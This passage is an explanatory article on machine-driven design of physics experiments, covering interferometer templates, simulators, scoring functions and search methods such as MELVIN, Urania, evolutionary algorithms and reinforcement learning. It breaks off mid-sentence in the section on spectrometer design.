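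Making a mirror transparent does not remove it from the setup completely. Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, point out that a laser at zero power has no effect, whereas a transparent mirror still loses some light. They assume a loss of five parts per million per pass, so light that makes 300 round trips in a cavity would cross an idle mirror 600 times and lose about 0.3 per cent. Power limits can cause a bigger problem. The mirrors in their model may reflect up to 3.5 megawatts but transmit only 2 kilowatts, so a transparent mirror in a strong beam can exceed the limit even though it has no useful function. The only complete solution is to delete the mirror from the simulation.

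The number of structures grows much faster than the number of settings. A 3×3 grid has 36 mirrors. If each is either present or absent, there are 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, combinations. A 5×5 grid has only about two and a half times as many settings, but its 100 mirrors have about 10³⁰ combinations. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, a web page by Adhikari's research group, gives the same approximate figure and estimates that people have explored perhaps ten fundamentally different layouts in 60 years. Many of the combinations are useless, for example because no light reaches the detector.

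### Is this just tuning with more settings?

One could object that optimising the template is still tuning, because the grid never changes. The optimiser looks for better values of 187 numbers, just as the accelerator and cold-atom programs did with 7 or 55. In the notation of the first section, it solves min L(s₀, θ) with the whole grid as s₀, which is the definition of tuning. The same objection applies to Theseus between deletions, when it only adjusts weights.

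The structure that matters is that of the instrument someone would build, not the grid used to describe it. Settings at their extremes change which parts are connected. In the single cell, they determine whether light meets a Michelson interferometer or a cavity, and a laboratory would have to arrange its parts differently for each. Every θ in the template therefore corresponds to a pair (s, θ′), where s is the structure formed by the parts that still have an effect and θ′ is the list of their settings. Minimising over θ searches all the pairs in the template. The algorithm can be the same one that people use for tuning, but the numbers it adjusts describe many structures instead of one.

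This means that tuning and structure search differ in degree. Any design with a recycling mirror includes a simpler design in which that mirror is transparent, and the tuning by Miao and colleagues switched off one of two laser beams. But an ordinary design includes only reduced versions of what a person has already drawn, while the quasi-universal interferometer also includes a vast number of arrangements that nobody has drawn.

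A search on a template may do little more than tune the settings. *ADAPT for Science* (Feng, Ni and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which language models improve both the starting points and the optimiser for searches on 3×3 grids. For one detector, a standard optimiser called Adam adjusted the settings but left the initial structure largely intact. ADAPT reduced the contributions of three branches of the light path almost to zero, which left a simpler instrument. With the same computing budget, ADAPT reached a final loss of 0.155, compared with 0.666 for Adam (lower is better). The comparison shows that one encoding can produce a new structure or a tuned version of the old one, depending on the search. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from removing the branches, because ADAPT also selected its own starting point.

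Part of the objection still holds despite this reply, because people still choose the template and the parts. All the arms in the grid are horizontal or vertical, so a search cannot find a detector with arms at 60 degrees. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari also note that their solutions use only a limited set of optical techniques, and suggest that more exotic quantum states of light could bring further improvements. The optimiser cannot include those states in a design until someone adds them to the template.

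Caltech Experimental Gravity makes the stronger claim that every known interferometer layout is a special case of the template. It cites theorems showing that a mesh of beam splitters and phase shifters can perform any lossless linear transformation of a set of light beams. The "quasi" in the template's name is justified, because those theorems require a mesh large enough for the number of beams and don't cover the cavities and isolators that the template adds. A 3×3 grid, for example, has nine places for beam splitters and isolators, so a design that needs ten doesn't fit.

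The photon graphs have limits of the same kind. Mathematicians have proved that a six-vertex graph cannot produce a perfect six-photon GHZ state with three modes, because at least one unwanted term always appears. Theseus found weights that make the unwanted term as small as desired, but these weights also reduce the number of successful events. PyTheus can remove the term entirely, but only if the user allows two more photons, and therefore two more vertices.

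A program can sometimes work around a missing part. MELVIN's toolbox had no filters to dim a beam, so the program used beam splitters to discard half the light. But no search can use a physical effect that its encoding leaves out. In the abstract of their talk *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Klimesch and Krenn therefore treat engineering an expressive search space as part of the research.

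### Choosing an encoding

| | List of components | Photon-pair graph | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Anything the toolbox can build within the size limit | Photon experiments with a chosen number of paths and modes | Anything that fits in the grid |
| Smoothness | Changes of structure are jumps | Smooth | Continuous, but sometimes very steep |
| Redundancy | Different lists can describe the same setup | Different weights can give the same state | High, because many parts may be idle |
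| Ease of reading | The parts are clear, but their purpose may not be | Good after the program has deleted unnecessary edges | Poor until someone removes the idle parts |

A continuous encoding can still be difficult to search. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues found that changing a single setting in the quasi-universal interferometer can alter the predicted performance by up to ten orders of magnitude. The route between two good structures may also pass through bad ones. In the single cell, lowering the beam splitter's reflectivity from 0.5 to 0 is one of the changes that turn the Michelson interferometer into the cavity. But if the top laser is still the only one on, this change reduces the signal's slope from 0.45 to zero. An optimiser that accepts only improvements would never accept this change if it were made alone.

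A description can be redundant in several ways. Five holograms in five separate paths can be listed in 120 orders, all describing the same setup. In the four-source graph, only the products w₁w₂ and w₃w₄ matter, so doubling w₁ and halving w₂ changes nothing. In the single cell, the top and bottom mirrors can have any reflectivity without affecting the cavity.

Idle parts also use computing time. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues used a simplified 3×3 grid with 169 settings, and the standard simulator could not calculate slopes directly. Estimating them took 170 runs of about 1.2 seconds each, so each step took more than three minutes. Each setting of an idle part used as much of that time as a setting that mattered.

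Some choices, such as a mirror's material or a detector's position, don't fit naturally on a continuous scale. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues avoided the problem by fixing the grid size, the orientation of the beam splitters and the position of the detector. This made methods easier to compare, but they warn that such restrictions limit a search to rediscovering known designs.

Feng and colleagues describe a 3×3 grid with nine letters for the cells and twelve symbols for the positions around the boundary, followed by continuous numerical settings. Each cell can hold an ordinary or a directional beam splitter in any of four orientations, so the nine cells alone allow 8⁹, or about 134 million, patterns. To measure how different two structures are, the program compares their letters cell by cell, scoring 0 for a match, 0.25 for a different orientation and 1 for a different type of part, and then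 averages the scores. ADAPT uses this distance, together with a similar comparison of the boundaries, to find earlier designs that may be good starting points.

*Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks* (2026) also keeps some choices discrete. It combines gradient-based optimisation of the continuous settings with reinforcement learning, which learns from rewards and doesn't need a slope. Researchers can also write designs as computer code, which can describe a whole family of setups in a few lines.

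## Scoring a setup that has not been built

An encoding lets a program represent a new setup, but the program also needs a way to evaluate it. Nobody can build every candidate, so the program has to score candidates in simulation. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues needed about 95 million simulator runs to optimise 256 designs on a 3×3 grid over five days. According to KopalniaWiedzy.pl, the key skill of such programs is simulating a setup before anyone builds it. Krenn already relied on simulation in his first search, as a student in Vienna. The University of Vienna reports that he described the available components mathematically and left an algorithm to combine them overnight.

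A structure search also needs a more accurate simulator than tuning does. It compares the scores of many unfamiliar setups and keeps the highest, so it tends to pick setups whose simulated scores are too high. Suppose all the candidates are equally good and each simulated score has a random error of about 10 per cent. On average, the best score will be about 15 per cent too high among ten candidates and about 32 per cent too high among 1,000.

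### How Finesse calculates the light

Finesse is the standard simulator for gravitational-wave detectors. Bond and colleagues, some of whom develop it, say it began in 1997, when physicists needed it for the GEO 600 detector in Germany. The developers later extended it for LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA. *Frequency domain interferometer simulation with higher-order spatial modes* explains how Finesse turns the user's description of an interferometer into a set of linear equations and solves them for the light at every point.

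The cavity from the mirror example needs only one such equation. Let a be the amplitude of the light just inside the first mirror and a₀ the amplitude of the incoming beam. The light inside is the sum of what has just entered and what has returned from a round trip:

a = √(1 − ρ) a₀ + ρ e^(iφ) a

Here ρ is the reflectivity of both mirrors and φ is the phase gained in one round trip. Solving for a, and assuming the second mirror transmits a fraction 1 − ρ of the power, gives the same formula for P as before. It also gives the power inside the cavity, which can reach 1/(1 − ρ) times the incoming power, or 10 times at ρ = 0.9 and 100 times at ρ = 0.99.

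In Finesse, each component has its own equations, which stay the same whatever the component is connected to, so physicists can use the program on arrangements that nobody has tried. They would not have this reason to trust a formula fitted to the performance of existing detectors.

The equations still rest on assumptions. *A matter of perspective* (2025) describes Finesse as suitable mainly for linear optical systems that are steady or change slowly. The equations can have a solution even for an arrangement that would never settle into a steady state, so physicists have to check stability separately.

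### From noise to a score

Krenn and colleagues use Finesse to calculate the strain sensitivity of a design,

h(f) = noise at frequency f / response at frequency f

To find the response, the simulator stretches the horizontal spaces while shrinking the vertical ones, then does the reverse, as a gravitational wave would, and calculates how much the output signal changes. The noise includes quantum fluctuations that enter through every open port and fluctuations in the lasers' intensity and frequency. The team assumed the laser fluctuations were the same as in Advanced LIGO's third observing run. A lower h means the detector can sense a smaller stretch.

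The search needs a single number, so the program calculates h at 100 frequencies and combines the results. Feng and colleagues use the score

L = (1/100) Σ log₁₀[h(fₖ) / h_ref(fₖ)] + penalties

where h_ref belongs to a fixed reference detector and lower is better. Without penalties, a design that halves h at every frequency scores −0.30, and one that reduces it tenfold scores −1. A design that is worse than the reference scores above zero, so this formula avoids the misranking in the cost function of Miao and colleagues.

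The choice of frequencies determines what kind of detector the search looks for. Krenn and colleagues had four targets:

| Target | Frequency band |
|---|---|
| General-purpose detector, for example for black-hole mergers | 20–5,000 Hz |
| Mergers of black holes left by the earliest stars | 10–30 Hz |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 Hz |
| Neutron-star mergers and their aftermath | 800–3,000 Hz |

They also gave every setting a range. Light paths could be between 10 centimetres and 4 kilometres long, and suspended mirrors could weigh between 10 grams and 200 kilograms. Squeezing could not exceed 10 decibels. Every mirror had to transmit at least 15 parts per million of the light, which rules out the perfect mirror that would score best in the cavity example.

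The program can enforce these ranges by never proposing a value outside them. Optical power depends on many settings at once, so the program cannot limit it this way. Instead, Finesse calculates the power at each component, and the score includes a penalty where the power is too high. The limits are 3.5 megawatts for reflected light and 10 milliwatts at the detector. For transmitted light, Krenn and colleagues give a limit of 2 kilowatts in their main list and 5 kilowatts in their appendix.

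Some of the resulting designs reach these limits. The supernova and neutron-star designs that the team analysed in detail contain mirrors of 10 grams, the lightest allowed, and the general-purpose design uses the maximum 10 decibels of squeezing. With different limits, the search would probably have found different designs. The main score left out thermal noise, and after finding too much of it, the team raised the minimum path length to 5 metres for its simplified designs.

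### How a search exploits the score

Krenn and colleagues report that when the program calculated the score at fewer than 100 frequencies, the search often produced pathological designs with very narrow resonances exactly at those frequencies.

In an invented example, a supernova search covers 200 to 1,000 Hz but calculates h only at 280, 440, 600, 760 and 920 Hz. Design A is twice as sensitive as the reference across the whole range. Design B is 1,000 times as sensitive as the reference in 2 Hz bands centred on those five frequencies, and no better than the reference everywhere else.

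| How the program calculates the score | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| At the five frequencies | −0.30 | −3.00 |
| At 100 frequencies, 8 Hz apart, all outside the dips | −0.30 | 0 |
| Average over the whole band | −0.30 | −0.04 |

The five-point score makes B look far better than A, although B's dips cover only 10 of the 800 hertz. The 100-point score misses the dips, which slightly underrates B but ranks the designs correctly. A search could move the dips onto those 100 frequencies, but each dip would improve the score by only 0.03, so B would need eleven of them to beat A.

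Even 100 frequencies leave gaps. Feng and colleagues space theirs evenly on a logarithmic scale from 20 to 5,000 Hz, so neighbouring points near 1,000 Hz are about 57 Hz apart. A narrow peak in the noise could fall between them as easily as a dip. Recalculating the winning setup's score at different frequencies takes little computation and would reveal either problem.

A penalty can also let through designs that exceed a limit. When a power P is above its limit T, Feng and colleagues add 1 − T/P to the score. If 3 kilowatts pass through a mirror with a limit of 2, the penalty is one third, and a design can offset that by being 2.2 times as sensitive. The penalty for one component never reaches 1, so a tenfold gain in sensitivity outweighs any single violation, however large. Feng and colleagues therefore use the penalty only to guide the search, and at the end they accept a design only if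 every power is within its limit.

Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues chose a much harsher penalty. It jumps by about 10 as soon as a power crosses its limit, and a design would have to be at least 20,000 times as sensitive to make up for that. Above the limit, the penalty keeps rising steadily with the logarithm of the power, which gives the optimiser a slope to follow back down. The penalty Feng and colleagues used flattens out, and at ten times the limit its slope is only a hundredth of its slope just above the limit.

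### Simulators that also calculate slopes

Finesse cannot calculate slopes directly, so an optimiser needs many runs for each step. In *A Differentiable Interferometer Simulator for the Computational Design of Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2025), Klimesch and Krenn identify these extra runs as a bottleneck and present a simulator that avoids them.

A differentiable simulator breaks the calculation into simple operations, such as additions and multiplications, whose slopes are known, and combines these slopes using the chain rule. With the most suitable version of this method, finding the slopes for all the settings takes about as much computation as a few ordinary runs, however many settings there are.

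Klimesch and Krenn's simulator, Differometor, closely follows the design of Finesse. According to its page on PyPI, an online library of Python software, optimisation can be up to 160 times as fast as with Finesse, partly because Differometor can run on a graphics processor. In one example, it starts from random settings for LIGO Voyager and optimises them in about two minutes. In a few quick tests, around a third of the runs ended with better sensitivity than the original design. But the example has no power limits, and such a solution "probably burns the mirrors", according to the page.

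Researchers can also train a neural network to imitate a slow simulator, as Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues did with a method called SPROUT. They first trained a network on a million random designs to predict the sensitivity at 101 frequencies and the power at each component. Fewer than 5 per cent of these designs met the power limits. The team then used the network to optimise 200,000 designs, checked a million samples from these runs with Finesse, and trained the network again on the results. They repeated this cycle five times.

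Checking matters because an optimiser will find the places where the network is wrong, just as it finds gaps between frequencies. Adding those cases to the training data corrects the network where the search is most likely to go next. The table compares the best sensitivities with those from five days of direct optimisation with Finesse (lower is better).

| Grid | Settings | Finesse alone, 5 days | SPROUT | Total time for SPROUT |
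|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1×1 | 29 | 2.3 × 10⁻²⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻²³ | 9 hours |
| 2×2 | 85 | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ | 16 hours |
| 3×3 | 169 | 1.7 × 10⁻²¹ | 7.9 × 10⁻²⁴ | 26 hours |

On the largest grid, SPROUT's best design was about 200 times as sensitive as the best design found with Finesse alone. On the smallest grid, where each slope needed only 30 runs, Finesse alone did nearly five times better than SPROUT. SPROUT also used graphics processors, so the times don't reflect equal amounts of computing.

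A less accurate network can still be useful. *Graph Neural Networks for Interferometer Simulations* (2025) argues that it only has to recognise designs that are unlikely to perform well, so that the search can discard them early. But the search may also discard an unusual but good design, and nobody would notice because the full simulator would never run on it.

### Particle detectors and the MODE collaboration

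Particle physicists are trying to obtain slopes for an even longer calculation. The MODE collaboration (Machine-learning Optimized Design of Experiments) aims to calculate how each design choice affects the final physics result, through the detector, its readings and the software that analyses them. Dorigo, Giammanco and colleagues set out the collaboration's plans in a 2022 white paper, *Toward the End-to-End Optimization of Particle Physics Instruments with Differentiable Programming*. Lukas Heinrich, who co-wrote the *Nature* review, also contributed to the white paper. Aehle, Arsini and colleagues published a progress report in 2023.

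MODE researchers began with simple detectors. *TomOpt* (2023) optimises detectors for muon tomography, which uses muons to image the inside of objects that people cannot enter or open. Muon tomography software usually has to reconstruct only one particle at a time. According to *TomOpt*, physicists did not yet have an accurate differentiable model of the whole process for most other experiments.

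The difficulty comes partly from how particle simulators work. Geant4, the most widely used, follows each particle through matter in short, partly random steps. Each step ends at the next interaction or the next boundary between materials, whichever comes first. In *Exploring the Boundaries of Differentiable Radiation Transport and Detector Simulation*, Krupa, Zhao and colleagues (2026) calculated slopes for a simpler program that uses the same kind of steps. They simulated a calorimeter, which measures a particle's energy, with 50 layers of lead alternating with 50 of liquid argon.

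If a boundary moves by a small distance Δb, the length of a step that ends there changes by

Δb / cos β

where β is the angle between the particle's path and the line perpendicular to the boundary. For a particle that hits the boundary head-on, this is just Δb. At an angle of 1.55 radians, or about 89 degrees, it is 48 times as much. Particles that travel backwards cause even more trouble because they can cross boundaries repeatedly. They made up only a few per cent of the tracks but accounted for more than 99 per cent of the sum of the squared slopes.

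Krupa and colleagues ignore the boundaries' contribution to the slope for both kinds of particle. This does not change how the simulated particles behave, but it makes the slopes slightly biased, though steady enough to guide an optimiser.

Choosing a score is also harder for particle detectors. *On the Co-Design of Scientific Experiments and Industrial Systems* (Dorigo, Vischia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of SHiP, a proposed CERN experiment that needs a magnetic shield to deflect unwanted muons. Calculating how a shield affects the final result takes a lot of computing, so an earlier team scored each shield with a simple formula for how much each muon matters. Dorigo and colleagues found that such shortcuts often improve on the original design but often fall short of what researchers could achieve by optimising hardware and analysis software together. For instance, if one detector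 has less background noise and another has a more stable signal strength, the better choice may depend on which problem the software can correct.

### Why slopes don't lead to new structures

All these slopes describe changes to settings. In the calorimeter, the optimiser can use a slope to decide whether to make the lead thicker, but not whether to add a 51st layer, because the number of layers must be whole. A new component also adds new equations to the simulator. Differometor, for example, builds the equations for one arrangement and reuses them throughout an optimisation.

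A template avoids part of the problem by letting components fade out. Deleting a component can still make the score jump, because even an idle mirror loses a little light until someone removes it from the simulation.

Fading a component back in can also be difficult. To keep each setting within its range, Feng and colleagues write a reflectivity R between 0 and 1 as

R = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

and let the optimiser change u, which can take any value. The slope with respect to u is R(1 − R) times the slope with respect to R. That factor is 0.25 when R is one half but only about 0.001 when R is 0.001. Simple gradient descent may therefore leave a nearly transparent mirror switched off even if the design would benefit from it, unless the score responds very strongly to R.

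SPROUT has the same restriction because Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues trained each network for one fixed arrangement. They suggest that future networks could also choose components and connections, but those networks would need training data covering all those options.

### Could one simulator cover all of physics?

According to KopalniaWiedzy.pl, Krenn's team hopes to build a universal physics simulator that could let machines choose the parts of an apparatus, much as they already take over tedious calculations.

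Such a tool would first need a common way to describe different components and how they affect each other. Finesse solves equations for steady light, whereas Geant4 uses random sampling to simulate the paths of individual particles. Even within a single interferometer, laser light heats a mirror and changes its shape, which in turn changes the light. Krenn and colleagues list thermal distortion, mechanics and more complicated beam shapes among the effects that future searches could include.

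The simulator would also have to be fast. The search used about 1.5 million processor-hours, mainly to run the simulator Finesse, even though one run for a 3×3 grid takes about a second. If each run took a day, the 95 million runs in the SPROUT comparison would take one computer about 260,000 years. Researchers can train a network to imitate a slow simulator, but training and checking SPROUT still required 6.6 million runs of Finesse for each grid size.

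Krenn and colleagues expect their approach to work where there are a huge number of possible designs, a clear objective, and a reliable, reasonably fast simulator. According to KopalniaWiedzy.pl, the most promising areas are counterintuitive ones where people have little experience, such as using entanglement in electron microscopes. But that inexperience also means there are few existing experiments to test a simulator against.

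A program can predict how an unbuilt quantum optics setup would behave, because the rules for how beam splitters and mirrors act on a few photons are well established. In a fusion reactor, by contrast, the plasma is turbulent and detailed calculations are slow, so physicists often rely on approximations that they have tested only on existing machines. A search for a new kind of reactor would soon reach designs for which nobody knows whether those approximations are accurate.

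## Search methods that choose the structure

A simulator can score a design, but a search also needs a rule for choosing which design to try next. The simplest rule is to choose at random. Other rules use the scores of earlier designs, which saves time but can trap a search near a mediocre design.

### Random assembly: MELVIN

MELVIN began as a way to speed up guesswork. In late 2013, Krenn and his colleagues in Vienna wanted to entangle three photons in a state that nobody had yet made,

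|000⟩ + |111⟩ + |222⟩

This is a GHZ state in which each photon has three possible values instead of two. Physics World's *Computer program dreams up new quantum experiments* traces the idea to Krenn's colleague Mehul Malik, who wondered whether such a state was possible. According to Anil Ananthaswamy's 2021 Scientific American article, the team spent weeks designing setups on blackboards and calculating what each would produce, but every one failed. In the University of Vienna's *Quantum experiments designed by machines* (2016), Krenn said he had concluded that they were only trying random arrangements, which a computer could do thousands of times faster.

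Krenn first wrote a program that calculated the output of a given setup, then extended it to assemble the setups too. He ran it overnight, and after a few hundred thousand trials it had found one correct solution, according to Scientific American's *Physicists Unleash AI to Devise Unthinkable Experiments*. In APS Physics' *Computer Chooses Quantum Experiments*, he recalls finding a file called "solution.txt".

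The setup that Krenn and colleagues published for this state has only four parts after the photon sources. Two crystals each emit a pair of photons with opposite twists, which can be 0 and 0, 1 and −1, or −1 and 1. One pair travels along paths A and B and the other along C and D, so there are nine combinations. The program then calculates the effect of each part:

1. A parity sorter, which separates even twists from odd ones, acts on B and C. Only five combinations still send one photon to each detector.
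2. A mirror reverses the twist in path A.
3. A hologram lowers the twist in path A by 2.
4. A beam splitter mixes A and C. Each of the five combinations becomes two, and two of the resulting ten cancel, which leaves eight.

The experimenters then keep only the events in which the detector on path A registers an equal mixture of twists 0 and 1. Three terms remain for the photons in B, C and D:

|0, −2, 0⟩ + |−1, −3, −1⟩ − |1, 1, 1⟩

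Each photon has a different twist in each term, so relabelling the twists and adjusting one sign gives the state the team wanted.

MELVIN does this algebra for every random setup and applies a test the user has written. In the three-photon search, each photon had to be entangled with the others as strongly as possible. The program found setups for 51 different kinds of entanglement. Only one of these kinds was the GHZ state the team had been looking for, although Scientific American's 2016 report and Physics World describe all 51 as ways to make GHZ states.

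A random setup usually contains parts that do nothing. MELVIN removes parts and recalculates the result, replaces complicated parts with mirrors where it can, and rearranges the paths. It sometimes has to remove several parts at once. For example, four beam splitters in a row can form two interferometers that together have no effect, but removing only one of the beam splitters would change the result.

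Krenn and colleagues measured how much faster MELVIN becomes when it stores successful setups as new parts. They had it search for cyclic operations, which take a photon through a series of states and back to the first. Without stored parts, MELVIN ran for 250 hours and found a four-step cycle three times and a six-step cycle four times, but never a cycle of three or eight steps. With stored parts, it found all four kinds in each of ten runs, always within eight hours.

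The eight-step design shows why storing parts helps. It is a list of 13 operations, ten of which, in order, make up the four-step design. If each operation had 20 options, a random list of 13 would match it about once in 8 × 10¹⁶ tries. With the four-step design stored as a 21st option, the list has only four items, and a random list of four would match it about once in 194,000 tries. Stored parts can also lead a search into a dead end, so MELVIN deletes some of them at random. Krenn and colleagues chose not to keep the most useful ones because this would have favoured solutions similar to those already found.

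Random assembly can change any part of the structure and does not need gradients. It is also not biased toward symmetric designs. Anton Zeilinger, who led the group, said in the University of Vienna release that people tend to look for setups with the same symmetry as the state they want, whereas MELVIN's simplest solution was asymmetric.

The main weakness is that a failed trial gives no information about what to try next. A setup one part away from working fails just as a useless one does. If each part has 20 options, a solution that needs one more part takes about 20 times as long to find. *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (2022) points out that MELVIN relies heavily on random search, and that its successor Theseus replaced this with gradient-based search. *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* also says that searches over discrete structures are normally inefficient,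 but argues that people can often interpret the results.

Other physicists disagreed about how much MELVIN had achieved. In APS Physics, Nicolas Gisin of the University of Geneva called the paper original and unusual, but he told Scientific American that he was not impressed. Seth Lloyd of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compared the method to simulating drug molecules before making them. Daniel Greenberger, one of the physicists after whom GHZ states are named, told Physics World that the method would work best with a limited set of equipment and experiments that were not too complicated.

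### Gradient search in a template: Urania

Urania searches the template for gravitational-wave detectors by following slopes from many starting points at once. Krenn and colleagues begin with a pool of thousands of designs. Some are entirely random, and others include solutions from searches in different frequency bands. About 1,000 processes then run in parallel, and each repeats the same steps:

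1. Choose a design from the pool, with better designs more likely to be chosen.
2. Add a little random noise to its settings.
3. Adjust the settings until the score stops improving.
4. If the result is better than the original, put it in the original's place.

Meanwhile, other processes choose designs from the pool and try to simplify them by removing elements that have no effect on the sensitivity. They add the smaller designs to the pool.

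For the third step, Urania uses a version of BFGS, an optimiser named after Broyden, Fletcher, Goldfarb and Shanno. Ordinary gradient descent uses only the slope, while BFGS also estimates how quickly the slope is changing. In the Michelson tuning example, the first step moved the beam splitter's reflectivity from 0.2 to 0.47, and the slope of the cost changed from −1.08 to −0.108. Dividing the change in slope by the distance moved gives a curvature of 3.6. The next step is the remaining slope divided by this curvature, or 0.03, which brings the reflectivity to its best value of 0.5, whereas gradient descent reached only 0.497. In a template with 187 settings, BFGS estimates how each slope changes with every setting.

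BFGS is still a local method, so it can only improve the design it starts from. Urania's choice of starting points makes the search broader. It uses a Boltzmann distribution, in which the probability of choosing a design with loss L is proportional to

e^(−L/T)

where T controls how strongly the search favours good designs. If three designs have losses of −1, −0.5 and 0, then T = 0.5 gives them probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 per cent. At T = 0.1 the best design gets more than 99 per cent. Giving weaker designs a chance matters because a poor score may come from badly tuned settings rather than a poor structure.

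The added noise can push a design out of a shallow local optimum. But a little noise is unlikely to make all the changes needed to turn the Michelson interferometer in the single-cell example into a cavity, whereas a different random starting point may already be close to the cavity.

Krenn and colleagues plotted Urania's loss for five of the best designs for neutron-star mergers and saw long periods with almost no improvement, followed by sudden drops. They call these drops phase transitions and interpret them as moments when the search found a better strategy and then exploited it fully.

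A simple model shows how this can happen even when every step is small. Suppose two parts help only when used together, and the benefit is xy, where x and y measure how active each part is on a scale from 0 to 1. The slope with respect to x is y, so the search barely increases one part's activity while the other is almost off. If both start at 0.001 and the step size is 0.1, each step raises x and y by 10 per cent. After 48 steps the benefit is still below 1 per cent of its maximum, and someone who stopped the search there would conclude that the two parts were useless. The benefit reaches its maximum within the next 25 steps.

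The whole project used about 1.5 million processor-hours, equivalent to 1,000 processors running for two months. With 187 settings, each estimate of the slopes takes 188 runs of Finesse. At 1.2 seconds per run, that processor time would be enough for about 24 million estimates, shared among four astronomical targets and thousands of designs.

The search returned more than 50 designs that beat the tuned version of LIGO Voyager. The paper gives the total as 50, but its breakdown by target adds up to 59. An automatic step then simplifies the designs by setting each optic's transmission to its highest or lowest value and keeping the change if sensitivity barely drops. This typically removes most of the lasers and squeezed-light sources.

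### Evolutionary search: neutrino antennas

Evolutionary algorithms also keep a pool of designs, but they create new ones by combining and altering old ones instead of following slopes. Krenn and colleagues suggested evolutionary algorithms in 2016 as a possible improvement to MELVIN. The GENETIS project (Genetically Evolved Neutrino Telescopes for Improved Sensitivity) uses them to design antennas.

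When a very-high-energy neutrino hits an atom in ice, it can produce a short radio pulse. These neutrinos are so rare that physicists need detector stations spread over hundreds of square kilometres (Rolla, 2021, *Evolving Antennas for Ultra-High Energy Neutrino Detection*). A more sensitive antenna would let the same number of stations detect more neutrinos.

In *Using Evolutionary Algorithms to Design Antennas with Greater Sensitivity* (2021), each antenna's geometry is described by a list of six numbers. The algorithm starts with a population of these lists. The program XFdtd simulates how each antenna responds to radio waves, and a second simulation calculates how sensitive a neutrino experiment would be with that antenna, which is the antenna's fitness. Fitter antennas are more likely to become parents. The algorithm makes new antennas by combining numbers from two parents (crossover)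 and changing some numbers at random (mutation). It then simulates the new generation and repeats the process.

An earlier report on the project, *Evolving Antennas for Ultra-High Energy Neutrino Detection* (Rolla, 2020), divides the work into three parts. The team evolved simple wire antennas to test the algorithms, then evolved the response pattern that would work best for a given array, and finally the antennas themselves. The second part can show how an ideal antenna would respond, but there may be no real antenna with that pattern.

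The GENETIS team chose this method because it works well on complicated problems that may have many good solutions. A population can contain several different designs at once, whereas a single gradient search ends at one. The method also works when the simulator cannot calculate gradients.

However, combining two good designs can produce a useless one. In the single-cell template described earlier, the Michelson design uses the top laser and the cavity uses the left one. A child that inherits its lasers from the Michelson design and everything else from the cavity has only the top laser on and a beam splitter with a reflectivity of zero. The light goes straight down past the sensor, so the score is zero even though both parents work. The search still has to run a full simulation for every such failure. A population can also become so uniform that crossover produces nothing new.

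The project aimed to more than double the neutrino sensitivity of the antennas in ARA, an existing experiment. In 2021, the team was still planning to manufacture the antennas and put the best ones in the ice for initial tests.

The 2021 antenna search is closer to tuning than to structure search, although Adrien's account of the *Nature* review lists neutrino antennas among the fields where AI has explored the form of an experiment. Six numbers define each antenna in that search, and changing them alters the antenna's shape without adding parts or connecting them differently. The same kind of algorithm could search over structures if its lists of numbers could grow, for example through a mutation that added an antenna segment.

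### Reinforcement learning: particle detectors

A reinforcement-learning program, or agent, makes a series of decisions and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards that follow. *Active learning machine learns to create new quantum experiments* (2017), inspired by MELVIN, used this approach to design optical experiments. Qasim, Owen and Serra applied it to particle detectors in *Physics Instrument Design with Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The survey *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) describes their work as the first systematic use of reinforcement learning to design physics instruments.

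Qasim and colleagues avoid gradient methods because they can get stuck in a local optimum and can only adjust settings that someone has already defined. They cannot, for example, choose the number of layers in a calorimeter or what the layers are made of. Bayesian optimisation searches more broadly, but it is also limited to predefined settings and becomes inefficient when there are many of them.

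Qasim and colleagues support the second reason with changes physicists made to real detectors. In the early 2000s, physicists removed the tracking stations at the magnet of LHCb, a detector at CERN, to save money. The detector then performed better because particles scattered off less material. At NA62, another CERN experiment, physicists added a second calorimeter downstream after realising during operation that it would help them reject unwanted events. Qasim and colleagues argue that gradient methods could not find such solutions. Their argument is more convincing for the added calorimeter than for the removed stations, because if the amount of material in a station were a setting, a gradient method could reduce it towards zero, much as Urania fades out a mirror.

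In the first test, the agent designs a calorimeter one sensor layer at a time, choosing the distance to the next layer and one of three sensor types. The cheapest type costs 0.12 units per layer and the best costs 0.20. With a total budget of 6 units, the agent can afford 50 of the cheapest layers, 30 of the best, or a mixture.

The agent receives no reward until the design is finished, apart from a penalty if it places two layers too close together. The final score depends on the energy resolution, which is the spread of the measured energies as a percentage of their average:

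10S = −max(0, E₅₀ − 8) − max(0, E₁₀₀ − 5) − max(0, H₅₀ − 25) − max(0, H₁₀₀ − 18)

Here E and H are the resolutions for particles that produce electromagnetic and hadronic showers, and the subscripts give their energies in gigaelectronvolts. Resolutions of 10, 6, 30 and 20 per cent give a score of −1. A design that meets all four targets scores zero, and further improvements do not raise the score.

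A small neural network, the policy, gives the probability of each choice. Qasim and colleagues train it with proximal policy optimisation. After the agent builds some designs, this algorithm raises the probability of choices that led to good scores, but limits how far the probabilities can move in one update. With a typical limit of 20 per cent, raising a choice's probability from 10 per cent to more than 12 per cent in one update brings no further improvement in the training objective. This prevents a few lucky designs from changing the policy too much. The agent keeps trying less likely choices, which helps it avoid local optima but doesn't guarantee that it will find the best design.

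The agent receives only its current position along the calorimeter and how much of the budget it has used. This keeps the problem small, but the agent cannot distinguish between two designs that match on both, even if their earlier layers are quite different.

Reinforcement learning also needs many trials because the agent must use one score to guide dozens of choices. Qasim and colleagues could run enough trials because they simulated the particle showers once in Geant4 and reused the stored results. Evaluating a design then took about 0.02 seconds, so they could evaluate roughly 180,000 designs in an hour. They could reuse the showers because, in this simplified model, moving the sensors changes which part of a shower they record but not the shower itself. If the agent could also change the absorbing material, it would need new Geant4 simulations.

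The second test is a magnetic spectrometer, which finds a particle's momentum from how much a magnet bends its path. The agent chooses where to put tracking stations before and after the magnet and how finely to divide each one into sensors. At an energy of 10 gigaelectronvolts, the score is

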